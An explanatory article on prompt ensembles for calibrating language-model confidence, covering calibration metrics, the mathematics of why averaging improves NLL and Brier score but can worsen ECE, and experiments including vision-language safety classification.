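# Averaging over prompts to get better-calibrated confidence from language models

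## Confidence, calibration and the ways a prompt can vary

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. When the text is a multiple-choice question ending in "Answer:", the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D can serve as the model's confidence in each option. People use these probabilities to decide when to trust an answer and when to pass a case to a human. But the probabilities change when the same question is worded differently. One possible remedy is to run the model on a prompt ensemble, which is a set of prompts that ask one model the same thing, and average the probabilities. The average is meant to be better calibrated than the probabilities from a single prompt, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

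A school-science question from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) shows how a prompt can vary. The question is "Oxygen and sugar are the products of", and the options are cell division, digestion, photosynthesis and respiration. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Form of the prompt | What changes | Probability of "photosynthesis" |
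|---|---|---|
| Original | Instruction: "Answer with A, B, C or D." Photosynthesis is option C. | 0.80 |
| Reworded instruction | "Pick the correct option and give only its letter." | 0.65 |
| Reworded question | "Which process produces oxygen and sugar?" | 0.90 |
| Reordered options | Photosynthesis moves from C to A. | 0.45 |

The second row shows a change to the prompt template, the fixed wording and layout around each question. The third shows a paraphrase of the question, and the fourth shows an option permutation, which reorders the answer choices.

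Rewording a prompt can substantially change a model's confidence. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) had seven vision-language models label inputs U for unsafe or S for safe, using 15 prompt templates. Every template required the label as the first token, but some allowed a short explanation after it and others forbade any further output. For the same input, the standard deviation of the probability of "unsafe" across the 15 templates (the cross-prompt spread) averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. Most of the variance (87%) came from differences in wording among templates with the same output rules, rather than from whether the template allowed an explanation.

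Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models and found that most were robust to changes of prompt. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Xia and colleagues used open-ended questions and computed the spread only over prompts that led to equivalent answers. This excludes the cases where rewording changed the answer itself.

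*perturber* (2026), which describes a service for generating small text changes, gives an example in which a model changed its answer to a science question from "Metals conduct electricity" to "Metals have a low melting point" when only the question's surface text changed. The paper's examples are hand-picked, and over all 1,172 questions, realistic typos lowered accuracy by only 2.30 percentage points and extra spaces by 0.34. But accuracy is a poor measure of how often answers change, because a change from wrong to right cancels one from right to wrong.

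The order of answer options can matter more than wording. According to *QSTN* (2025), a paper on giving survey questionnaires to models, Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option over 20 times more often when it was listed last. This is an extreme case of letter preference, the tendency to favour a letter or position regardless of which option is there. The usual measure of order effects is the flip rate, the share of questions for which the model chooses a different option after the options are reordered. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that order mostly affects the choice among the few options a model already ranks highest, and that it changes the answer more often when the model is less certain.

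Averaging over prompts assumes that the variants mean the same thing. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes changes in framing, changes in format, and changes in option labels and order. It treats a changed answer as a failure only when the question has a correct answer. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so a model's confidence on them can't be calibrated against its accuracy.

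### Three ways to read confidence

The first readout is the probability of the answer token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model a question with lettered options and took the probability of each letter. The model needs to see the options because otherwise phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split the probability between them. In this format their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, so the result depended on the format as well as the model.

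Researchers usually divide each letter's probability by the sum over all the letters, so that the options add up to 1. This can hide the fact that the model gave almost no probability to any of the options. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, quoted a multiple-choice item inside a prompt and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. Qwen3-4B was about to answer the quoted item instead. The five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, yet after the division they looked like an ordinary forecast. On average across three Qwen3 models, that forecast distinguished readers who were right from readers who were wrong no better than chance. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" partly fixed the problem. Averaging over prompts won't help if every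 prompt in the ensemble has this fault, so it is worth checking the raw probability on the permitted answers first.

The second readout is the frequency of an answer over repeated samples. It doesn't require the model's internal probabilities, so it is the natural choice for models behind a commercial interface. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined it with rewording. They asked "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" in several versions and pooled the replies. Their main experiments compared six samples from one wording with one sample from each of six. Six samples can only give frequencies in steps of one sixth. With free-text answers, someone also has to decide whether "USA" and "The United States" count as the same reply.

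A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models 200 questions and scored their stated confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities but poorly calibrated in its stated confidence, or the reverse. Earlier comparisons listed in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) also reach different conclusions about which readout is better. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues preferred agreement among samples to stated confidence. The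 paper itself finds that the ranking can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. An improvement from averaging token probabilities is therefore not evidence that stated confidence has improved.

### Measuring calibration

Overconfidence, the simplest departure from calibration, means that average confidence exceeds accuracy. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model T5 answered the oxygen-and-sugar question by giving "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis", the correct answer, 0.00. For the typical single prompt in the experiments of Weng and colleagues, confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 points. Better models still have this problem, and *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models towards self-consistency,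 cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make it worse.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such gaps into one number. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

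Suppose a model gives ten answers with confidence 0.9 and seven are right, a gap of 0.2. It gives ten more with confidence 0.6 and six are right, a gap of 0. Each group is half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

Researchers choose the bins for ECE. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers and counted only the most likely option, whereas Weng and colleagues used fifteen bins of equal width and counted the probability of "unsafe". Such differences alone often mean that ECE values from different papers are not comparable.

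Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and it needs no bins. A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer gives a loss of 0.105, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so one confident error can outweigh dozens of good answers.

The Brier score averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, the penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for a right answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for a wrong one. The maximum penalty for any answer is 1.

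Unlike ECE, NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 70%.

AUROC instead measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. If two right answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

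A confidence score can rank answers perfectly and still be a poor estimate of the probability that each is correct. If fifty of a hundred answers are right with confidence 0.99 and the other fifty are wrong with confidence 0.95, the AUROC is 1. Yet average confidence is 0.97 and accuracy is 0.50, and anyone who accepts all answers above 0.90 accepts every error. Halving all the confidences would change the ECE a great deal but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same. A good ranking is enough for sending the least certain tenth of cases to a human reviewer, but calculating the expected loss from an error requires a calibrated probability.

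A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a method's confidence reflects anything about individual questions. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, half of all answers were right on average, and one estimator reported 0.5 every time. It had a perfect ECE of 0.00, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.25, worse than the 0.17 of an estimator that accounted for each question's difficulty.

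Papers sometimes conflate calibration with ranking. Cox and colleagues write of improved calibration but measure AUROC, so their results show how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, but not whether answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

### The ensemble mean and where it came from

With K prompts t₁ to t_K, the ensemble mean for answer a to input x is

p̄(a | x) = (1/K) × [p(a | x, t₁) + p(a | x, t₂) + … + p(a | x, t_K)]

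The average for the four prompts in the table above is (0.80 + 0.65 + 0.90 + 0.45) / 4 = 0.70. When the order of the options changes, probabilities have to be averaged by option, not by letter. If option C becomes option A, for example, the probability of C in the original order is averaged with the probability of A in the new one. The calculation needs no labelled examples, only one forward pass (one run of the model) per prompt.

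There are three common alternatives:

- A weighted mean gives some prompts more influence than others, usually with weights learned from labelled data, as in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025).
- A mean of log-probabilities averages ln p and rescales the result to add up to 1, which punishes any answer that even one prompt makes very unlikely.
- A majority vote counts which answer wins under each prompt and discards the probabilities.

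The method of averaging can change the answer. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, could name the maker of Microsoft's software DirectX. For "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT gave Intel a probability of 0.35 and Microsoft 0.11. For "___ released the DirectX", it gave Microsoft 0.17 and Intel 0.04 or less. For "DirectX is created by ___", it gave Microsoft 0.11 and Intel 0.10. The plain mean of the three probabilities favours Intel, at 0.15 or more against 0.13. The mean of log-probabilities favours Microsoft, because it gives more weight to Intel's very low probability on the second prompt.

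Researchers first combined prompts to improve accuracy rather than calibration. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know how many facts BERT held, and suspected that hand-written prompts missed some of them. They collected up to 40 prompts for each of 41 relations, such as birthplace or employer, by mining Wikipedia sentences and by translating prompts into German and back. The hand-written prompts got 31.1% of the facts right, the best single prompts 34.1%, and an ensemble with learned weights 39.6%. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, combined prompts because ten labelled examples are too few to show which prompt is good. They trained a separate copy of a model on each prompt and combined the scores, so theirs was an ensemble of models as well as of prompts. On restaurant reviews the worst prompt reached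 39.6% accuracy, the best 52.4% and the combination 51.7%. The combination therefore nearly matched the best prompt, which could only have been identified with the test labels. Both teams' main methods averaged on the logarithmic scale. In *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, a survey of the field, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) listed the plain average as the most intuitive variant and gave three reasons for ensembling: prompts complement each other, nobody has to find the best one, and performance becomes steadier. They did not list better probabilities as a reason, but experimenters began to apply the method to calibration between about 2021 and 2023.

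## What the mathematics of averaging guarantees

For any model, set of prompts and question, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the ensemble mean is at most the average NLL of the individual prompts. The same is true of the Brier score. Expected calibration error (ECE) has no such guarantee, and in some simple cases averaging increases ECE.

### Why NLL and the Brier score can't get worse

Suppose K prompts assign probabilities p₁ to p_K to the correct answer, with mean p̄. The proof for NLL uses the inequality ln u ≤ u − 1, which holds for every positive u because the line u − 1 touches the curve ln u at u = 1 and lies above it everywhere else.

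1. Setting u = p_k / p̄ gives ln p_k − ln p̄ ≤ p_k / p̄ − 1.
2. Average both sides over the K prompts. The average of p_k / p̄ is 1, so the right side becomes 0, and the average of ln p_k is at most ln p̄.
3. Reversing the signs gives −ln p̄ ≤ (1/K) × [−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln p_K].

The left side is the NLL of the mean and the right side is the average NLL of the prompts. They are equal only if all the prompts give the same probability. Since the inequality holds for each question, it also holds for the average over any set of questions.

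This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to any convex loss, meaning one whose graph curves upwards as −ln p does. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, review earlier uses of the argument for ensembles. The Brier score is also convex, but for that score there is an exact formula. Let y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and write each prompt's error as

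p_k − y = (p_k − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Now square both sides and average over the prompts. The cross term disappears because the differences p_k − p̄ average to zero, which leaves

Brier score of the mean = average Brier score of the prompts − variance of their probabilities

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). They add that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work, though it holds only for squared error and a plain average. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extends it to a family of scores that includes the Brier score for questions with more than two options.

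Here is an example with three prompts:

| | Probability of the correct answer | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.0025 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.1600 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.8100 |
| Average of the three scores | | 0.955 | 0.324 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.2025 |

The Brier score falls by 0.122. The variance of the three probabilities is (0.40² + 0.05² + 0.45²) / 3, which is also 0.122.

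Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most 0.25, so averaging can't lower the Brier score by more than that, but the reduction in NLL has no upper limit. If one prompt assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.999 and another assigns it 0.001, their average NLL is 3.45, but the NLL of the mean probability is 0.69. A large improvement in NLL on a benchmark can therefore come from a few questions where some prompts gave the correct answer a probability near zero.

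### Comparisons with the best prompt, accuracy and ECE

The guarantee is relative to the average prompt, not the best one. In the table, prompt 1 alone has an NLL of 0.051, far better than the mean's 0.598. There is a weaker guarantee relative to the best prompt. With K prompts, the mean is at least 1/K of the highest probability in the ensemble, so its NLL can exceed the best prompt's by at most ln K. That bound is 1.1 for three prompts and 2.7 for fifteen, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

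Over many questions, the mean can beat every individual prompt if the prompts fail on different questions. Suppose one prompt gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.1 on the second, and another prompt does the reverse. Each has an average NLL of 1.20. The mean is 0.5 on both questions, so its NLL is 0.69. By the identity above, the mean has a better Brier score than the best prompt exactly when the variance between prompts, averaged over questions, is larger than the difference between the prompts' average Brier score and the best prompt's. Weng and colleagues found that the mean of their 15 prompts had a lower NLL than the best single prompt for 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. They point out that this result is empirical and that Jensen's inequality doesn't guarantee it.

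Averaging can also reduce accuracy. If three prompts give the correct one of two options probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, two of them favour the correct option, but the mean is 0.40, so the averaged prediction is wrong. Mattei and Garreau prove, under some technical conditions, that adding members to a large ensemble improves accuracy on questions where the average over all possible members favours the correct answer, and reduces it where that average favours a wrong one. They tested this on a neural network that classified skin images as melanoma or a benign growth, creating ensemble members by randomly switching off parts of the network. NLL fell steadily as the ensemble grew, but overall accuracy showed no clear trend.

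Averaging two perfectly calibrated prompts can raise ECE, as the following example shows. In a set of yes-or-no questions, half have the answer yes. On each question, each prompt gives "yes" a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and favours the correct answer 80% of the time. The two prompts' errors are independent.

| | Share of questions | Confidence of the mean | Accuracy of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
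| Prompts agree | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Prompts disagree | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The prompts are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time, but their mean confidence is only 0.80. The mean is therefore less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.68 × (64/68 − 0.80) = 0.096, whereas each prompt alone has an ECE of 0. Averaging still improves the forecast by both proper scoring rules, lowering NLL from 0.500 to 0.429 and the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.131, because it separates the questions on which the prompts agree from those on which they don't.

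The size of this effect depends on how independent the prompts are. If the second prompt gave the same probability as the first on a random half of the questions, the accuracy when they agree would be 0.857 and the ECE would be 0.048. If it always gave the same probability, averaging would change nothing. Prompts given to the same model probably fall somewhere in between.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

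The confidence of an ensemble can't exceed the average confidence of its members. Wu and Gales (2021) prove this in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* by noting that each member gives the ensemble's top answer at most the probability it gives its own top answer. In the three-prompt example, if the question has only two options, the prompts give their own top answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, which average 0.82, while the ensemble's confidence is 0.55. So if the members' average confidence matches their average accuracy, an ensemble that is more accurate than its average member must be underconfident.

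Statisticians had found a similar problem in combining forecasts from different experts or models. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. They recommended recalibrating the average even when every individual forecast is calibrated.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give a formula for the amount of confidence lost on yes-or-no questions. They compare a forecast's actual Brier score with the score it should get if its probabilities are right. For a probability p, the expected score is p(1 − p), so it is 0.16 for p = 0.8. A forecast with an actual score above the expected one is overconfident, and one with an actual score below it is underconfident. For calibrated forecasts the difference is zero on average. Averaging changes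 it as follows:

(actual − expected) for the mean = average of (actual − expected) for the members − 2 × variance

The variance here is between members, averaged over questions. It counts twice because averaging lowers the actual score by the variance and also moves probabilities towards the middle, which raises the expected score by the same amount. In the example with two calibrated prompts, the variance is 0.09 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, or 0.029 on average. The mean's actual Brier score is 0.131 and its expected score is 0.189. The difference, 0.058, is twice the average variance. Krüger proves the same result for the wider family of scores.

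The formula also explains why averaging can help overconfident prompts. Weng and colleagues measured average cross-prompt spreads of 0.16 to 0.30. Squaring and doubling these spreads suggests that averaging shifted the difference towards underconfidence by at least roughly 0.05 to 0.18. For comparison, a prompt that is always 95% confident but right only 70% of the time has a difference of 0.225. Averaging could therefore remove a substantial part of a typical prompt's overconfidence.

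Rahaman and Thiery observed both effects in their experiments. They trained several neural networks to sort photographs into 100 classes and averaged the networks' probabilities, first without temperature scaling and then after scaling each network separately. Temperature scaling softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities with one number fitted on labelled examples.

| Networks | ECE, average network | ECE, ensemble | NLL, average network | NLL, ensemble |
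|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained (overconfident) | 9.8% | 5.9% | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| After temperature scaling (nearly calibrated) | 2.1% | 13.2% | 1.07 | 0.86 |

Averaging improved NLL for both the overconfident and the nearly calibrated networks, as the mathematics guarantees, and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 78.4% in both cases. But it improved ECE only for the overconfident networks. Averaging the nearly calibrated ones made their predictions underconfident and their ECE six times worse. Wu and Gales found the same underconfidence with three other network designs. These ensembles combined separately trained networks, whereas a prompt ensemble uses one network, but the formulas apply to any set of probabilities for the same question.

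This helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether ensembles improve calibration. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the forecasting literature, Hora showed in 2004 that averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident. Much early work on neural network ensembles used overconfident members, and Rahaman and Thiery argue that this led people to think ensembles inherently improve calibration.

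Greater variety among overconfident members should help further, because it increases the variance. Cooper Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, trained image classifiers with a different strength of distortion for each ensemble member. In every comparison on corrupted test images, this gave a lower ECE than using the same strength for all members. The largest improvement was from 28.7% to 24.7%. However, the distortions also changed the individual members, so greater variety may not be the only reason for the improvement.

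Fitting a temperature to the mean itself can correct underconfidence, but this requires labelled examples. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that adjusting the members before averaging can change which answer the ensemble chooses, even if each member's own choice stays the same.

### Averaging probabilities or log-probabilities

The mean of log-probabilities has a guarantee for NLL as well. It is the geometric mean of the prompts' probabilities for each answer, divided by the sum Z of these geometric means. Its NLL is

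average NLL of the prompts + ln Z

A geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means add up to 1, so Z, the sum of the geometric means, is at most 1. The improvement over the average prompt, −ln Z, is therefore never negative, and it is the same whichever answer is correct. Wood and colleagues also show that the improvement from the plain mean does depend on which answer is correct.

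Suppose there are two options, A and B, and the three prompts from the earlier example give A probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10. The plain mean for A is 0.55, while the mean of log-probabilities gives 0.595.

| | NLL if A is correct | NLL if B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three prompts | 0.955 | 1.339 |
| Plain mean | 0.598 | 0.799 |
| Mean of log-probabilities | 0.519 | 0.904 |

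The mean of log-probabilities improves on the average prompt by 0.435 whether A or B is correct. The plain mean improves on it by 0.357 if A is correct and by 0.541 if B is, so neither method is always better.

The two averages differ most when one prompt gives an answer a very low probability, as in the DirectX example. If a prompt gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero, averaging log-probabilities would also give it zero, and the NLL would be infinite. The plain mean avoids this because it is at least 1/K of the highest probability any prompt gives the answer. Averaging log-probabilities is reasonable if a near-zero probability is usually good evidence against an answer, but poor if it usually comes from an odd reading of the prompt.

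Theory doesn't settle the choice of average either, so experiments have to determine which works better for language models. One can define the best compromise as the set of probabilities closest on average to those of the individual prompts. Krüger shows that this is the plain mean if the Brier score defines the distance. The distance based on the logarithmic score isn't symmetric, so it leads to the plain mean when measured in one direction and to the mean of log-probabilities when measured in the other.

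Averaging log-probabilities instead of probabilities doesn't fix the underconfidence in the example with two calibrated prompts, because when both prompts give 0.8, both kinds of average are 0.8. Getting the correct 0.94 requires multiplying the odds. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying the odds from two independent prompts gives 16 to 1, or 0.94. But if the prompts share their mistakes, multiplying the odds counts the same evidence twice and produces overconfidence.

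### Why the gains level off

Let each prompt's error on a question be p_k − y, as in the Brier identity. Assume that the errors of every prompt average to zero over the questions and have the same variance s², and that the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of K such errors is

(1/K²) × [K s² + K(K − 1) ρ s²] = s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

Because the errors average to zero, this variance is also the Brier score of the ensemble mean. The term (1 − ρ)/K shrinks as the number of prompts grows, but ρs² remains no matter how many prompts are added. For example, with s² = 0.20 and ρ = 0.7, the Brier score is 0.200 for one prompt, 0.170 for two, 0.152 for five and 0.144 for fifteen, and it stays above 0.140 for any number of prompts.

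The correlation determines the size of the possible improvement, but not the fraction of it that K prompts achieve. That fraction is 1 − 1/K, which is 80% for five prompts and 93% for fifteen. Going from K − 1 prompts to K lowers the Brier score by (1 − ρ)s² / [K(K − 1)]. In the example, the second prompt lowers it by 0.030, the fifth by 0.003 and the fifteenth by 0.0003. Mattei and Garreau prove more generally that the same expression gives a minimum improvement for losses that curve upwards strongly enough.

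Rahaman and Thiery's results for ensembles of different sizes fit this pattern closely. They trained networks on 1,000 photographs with a method that tends to make them underconfident, then averaged the predictions of up to 15 networks.

| Number of networks | 1 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.435 | 0.432 |
| ECE | 7.3% | 12.4% | 13.4% | 13.9% |

Given only the scores for 1 and 15 networks, the formula predicts 0.438 for 4 networks and 0.434 for 8, within 0.002 of the measured values. ECE also levels off, but at a worse value than a single network's.

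If we averaged a very large number of the calibrated prompts from the earlier example, and their errors were independent, 80% of them would give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and 20% would give it 0.2. The mean would therefore be close to 0.68 on every question, and the NLL would fall to 0.386. Because the mean would always favour the correct answer, accuracy would be 100%. But confidence would be only 68%, so the ECE would be 0.32.

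Adding a prompt can also make the scores worse if it largely repeats one already in the ensemble. Mattei and Garreau prove that for a convex loss, the expected loss never rises as the ensemble grows if the members are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order carries no information. They give a counterexample with two independent members and a third that copies the first. The copied member then has two thirds of the weight, and if the two originals have uncorrelated errors with variance s², the variance of the average rises from 0.50s² to 0.56s². A paraphrase that changes only a word or two may be close to such a copy. In a related result, Krüger shows that the plain average is the best weighted average under the Brier score when all members have the same expected score and every pair disagrees to the same extent.

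Errors that all the prompts share remain in the average. If a model has learned a false fact and gives it a high probability under every wording, the mean will be high too. The formula above assumes that errors average to zero, and any shared bias adds its square to the Brier score however many prompts are used. A preference for a particular answer letter is an exception, because reordering the options moves the preference from one option to another, and averaging over the orderings can cancel it exactly.

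## Experiments that average over rewordings

Experiments are needed to tell whether prompts given to the same model make different enough errors for averaging to help much, and whether the individual prompts are overconfident enough for averaging to lower ECE. In most experiments with open models, the prompts differed enough and were overconfident enough for the average to be better calibrated than a typical prompt. But in the most detailed experiment, the averaged probabilities were often worse than always predicting the base rate.

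### The first experiments

Ensembles of separately trained networks were already a common way to improve calibration, but training and running several large language models is expensive. In 2023, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues proposed using an ensemble of prompts instead, made by paraphrasing the template or reordering the options, in *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*. Their method, CAPE, significantly improved the calibration of models trained to follow instructions, which are often overconfident. Weng and colleagues point out that CAPE was compared with the average performance of the single prompts, an easier standard than the best prompt.

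In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) tried the same idea on factual questions. A program rewrote each prompt, the model answered every version, and a final step combined the predictions. They found that confidence became a better guide to accuracy and that performance rose with the number of prompts. Accuracy improved for some models and fell for others. Both can happen because averaging can lower an overconfident model's confidence whether or not it improves the answer.

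According to their error analysis, the main difficulty was producing good rewordings. Even so, when Cox and colleagues compared several ways of varying a question without changing its meaning, full paraphrasing altered the text most and also improved the confidence estimates most. Paraphrasing also avoided the loss of accuracy that came with making the model's sampling more random.

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, measured accuracy instead of calibration, but their results matter for calibration too. They gave models a few solved examples followed by a new case, and varied the template that turned each example into text. For labelling film reviews as positive or negative, their lists of phrases and separators allowed 216 templates. A template that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. They ranked 30 templates for each of 19 models, and only a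 few pairs of models had at least seven of their top ten templates in common.

Averaging the probabilities over five random templates removed much of this variation. With two solved examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B labelled 83% of the reviews correctly using a single template, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. Averaging over five templates raised accuracy to 95% and reduced the standard deviation to 1 point. Falcon 40B improved from 79% to 93%, but the smaller Falcon 7B improved only from 77% to 81%. Voronov and colleagues also tried a majority vote, which did poorly on tasks with many classes.

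Such a large gain in accuracy could make calibration worse, because averaging can't raise confidence along with it. If the single templates for Llama 2 70B had been calibrated, with an average confidence of 83%, the ensemble's 95% accuracy would have left it underconfident by at least 12 points.

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* describes a similar trade-off in ordinary neural networks. Ensembles and data augmentation (using altered copies of the inputs) each improve calibration when used alone. Using both raised accuracy further but harmed calibration.

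### Fifteen ways to ask whether an image is unsafe

Weng and colleagues ran a more demanding test, comparing the mean with each individual prompt and with constant guesses that ignore the input.

The two safety benchmarks were UnsafeBench, with 2,037 test images (38% unsafe), and HoliSafe-Bench, with 4,031 pairs of an image and a text query (43% unsafe). The seven open models had between 4 and 30 billion parameters. Five of the 15 templates asked for the label alone, five allowed a short explanation after it, and five allowed a continuation in a set format, such as a reason in parentheses. Within each group, the wording differed only modestly. For example, one template began by telling the model that it was a safety classifier, while another just asked it to decide whether the input was unsafe.

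The score was the probability of U divided by the combined probability of U and S. Five of the models assigned over 92% of the probability to U and S combined on average, so the score left out little of it. MiniCPM-V-4.5 and Llama-3.2-11B assigned them between 59% and 86%, depending on the benchmark.

Even these modest changes in wording produced large spreads across prompts. The highest average spread was 0.30. A single image would have that spread if, for example, half of the prompts gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.2 and the other half gave it 0.8.

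Single prompts were also badly overconfident. Gemma-3-12B classified 74.9% of UnsafeBench images correctly with the median prompt (ranked by NLL), but its average confidence was 99.1%. Its confidence was above 90% on 94.5% of its errors.

The next table gives the NLL of the median prompt, the best prompt and the mean of all 15. The best prompt is the one with the lowest NLL on the test data, so nobody could have identified it in advance.

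| Model | UnsafeBench: median prompt | Best prompt | Mean | HoliSafe-Bench: median prompt | Best prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.866 | 1.198 | 0.689 | 2.373 | 1.338 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.505 | 1.218 | 0.623 | 1.996 | 1.028 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.811 | 0.629 | 0.623 | 1.359 | 0.666 | 0.857 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.934 | 0.678 | 0.566 | 1.248 | 0.993 | 0.682 |
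| Gemma-3-12B | 2.468 | 1.723 | 0.654 | 3.264 | 1.839 | 0.902 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.786 | 0.641 | 0.608 | 0.954 | 0.668 | 0.658 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.863 | 0.687 | 0.607 | 1.074 | 0.865 | 0.689 |

The mean had a lower NLL than the median prompt in all 14 cases. The best prompt beat the mean only once, for Qwen3-VL-30B on HoliSafe-Bench. This model's probabilities varied least with wording, and one of its prompts was far better than the rest.

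The mean had a lower ECE than the median prompt in all 14 cases and a lower ECE than the best prompt in 10. The four exceptions were all from Qwen3-VL-30B and MiniCPM-V-4.5. MiniCPM's probabilities varied a lot with wording, but its best prompt already had an ECE of 0.09 on one benchmark and 0.10 on the other, so there was less error to correct.

Averaging helped even without mixing output formats. Weng and colleagues also averaged only the five prompts within one group and compared the result with a single prompt from that group, chosen on training data. The mean had the lower NLL in at least 13 of 14 cases for every group. The improvement also didn't depend on how they chose the bins for ECE. Three of the 15 prompts were typically enough to get 60% of the improvement in NLL.

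The share of unsafe inputs mattered more. In many real filters most inputs are probably safe, so the researchers reweighted the data until only 5% were unsafe. The mean still had a clearly lower NLL than a single prompt chosen on training data in 12 of 14 cases. Its ECE was clearly lower in 10 cases but clearly higher in the other four.

They also tested batch calibration, a correction that takes less compute and needs no labels. It subtracts a prompt's average score over a batch of inputs from each score, which removes an overall bias towards one label. For one reference prompt, this reduced the average NLL from 1.37 to 1.28 and left ECE almost unchanged at 0.23. Averaging over 15 prompts gave an NLL of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.14. An overall bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" therefore accounted for only a small part of the reference prompt's error.

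### Comparison with a constant guess

Beating the best single prompt is a low standard, because in 8 of the 14 cases even that prompt had a worse NLL than the 0.693 from answering 50% every time. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HoliSafe-Bench, the prompt with the lowest NLL had an AUROC of 0.499, no better than chance. On the training data, this prompt made more mistakes than a typical prompt but was less confident in them, which was enough to give it the lowest NLL.

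As a harder test of the ensemble mean, Weng and colleagues compared it with a constant prediction of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in UnsafeBench's training data. The constant had a lower NLL for one of the seven models on UnsafeBench and for five of the seven on HoliSafe-Bench, although one of those five was nearly a tie.

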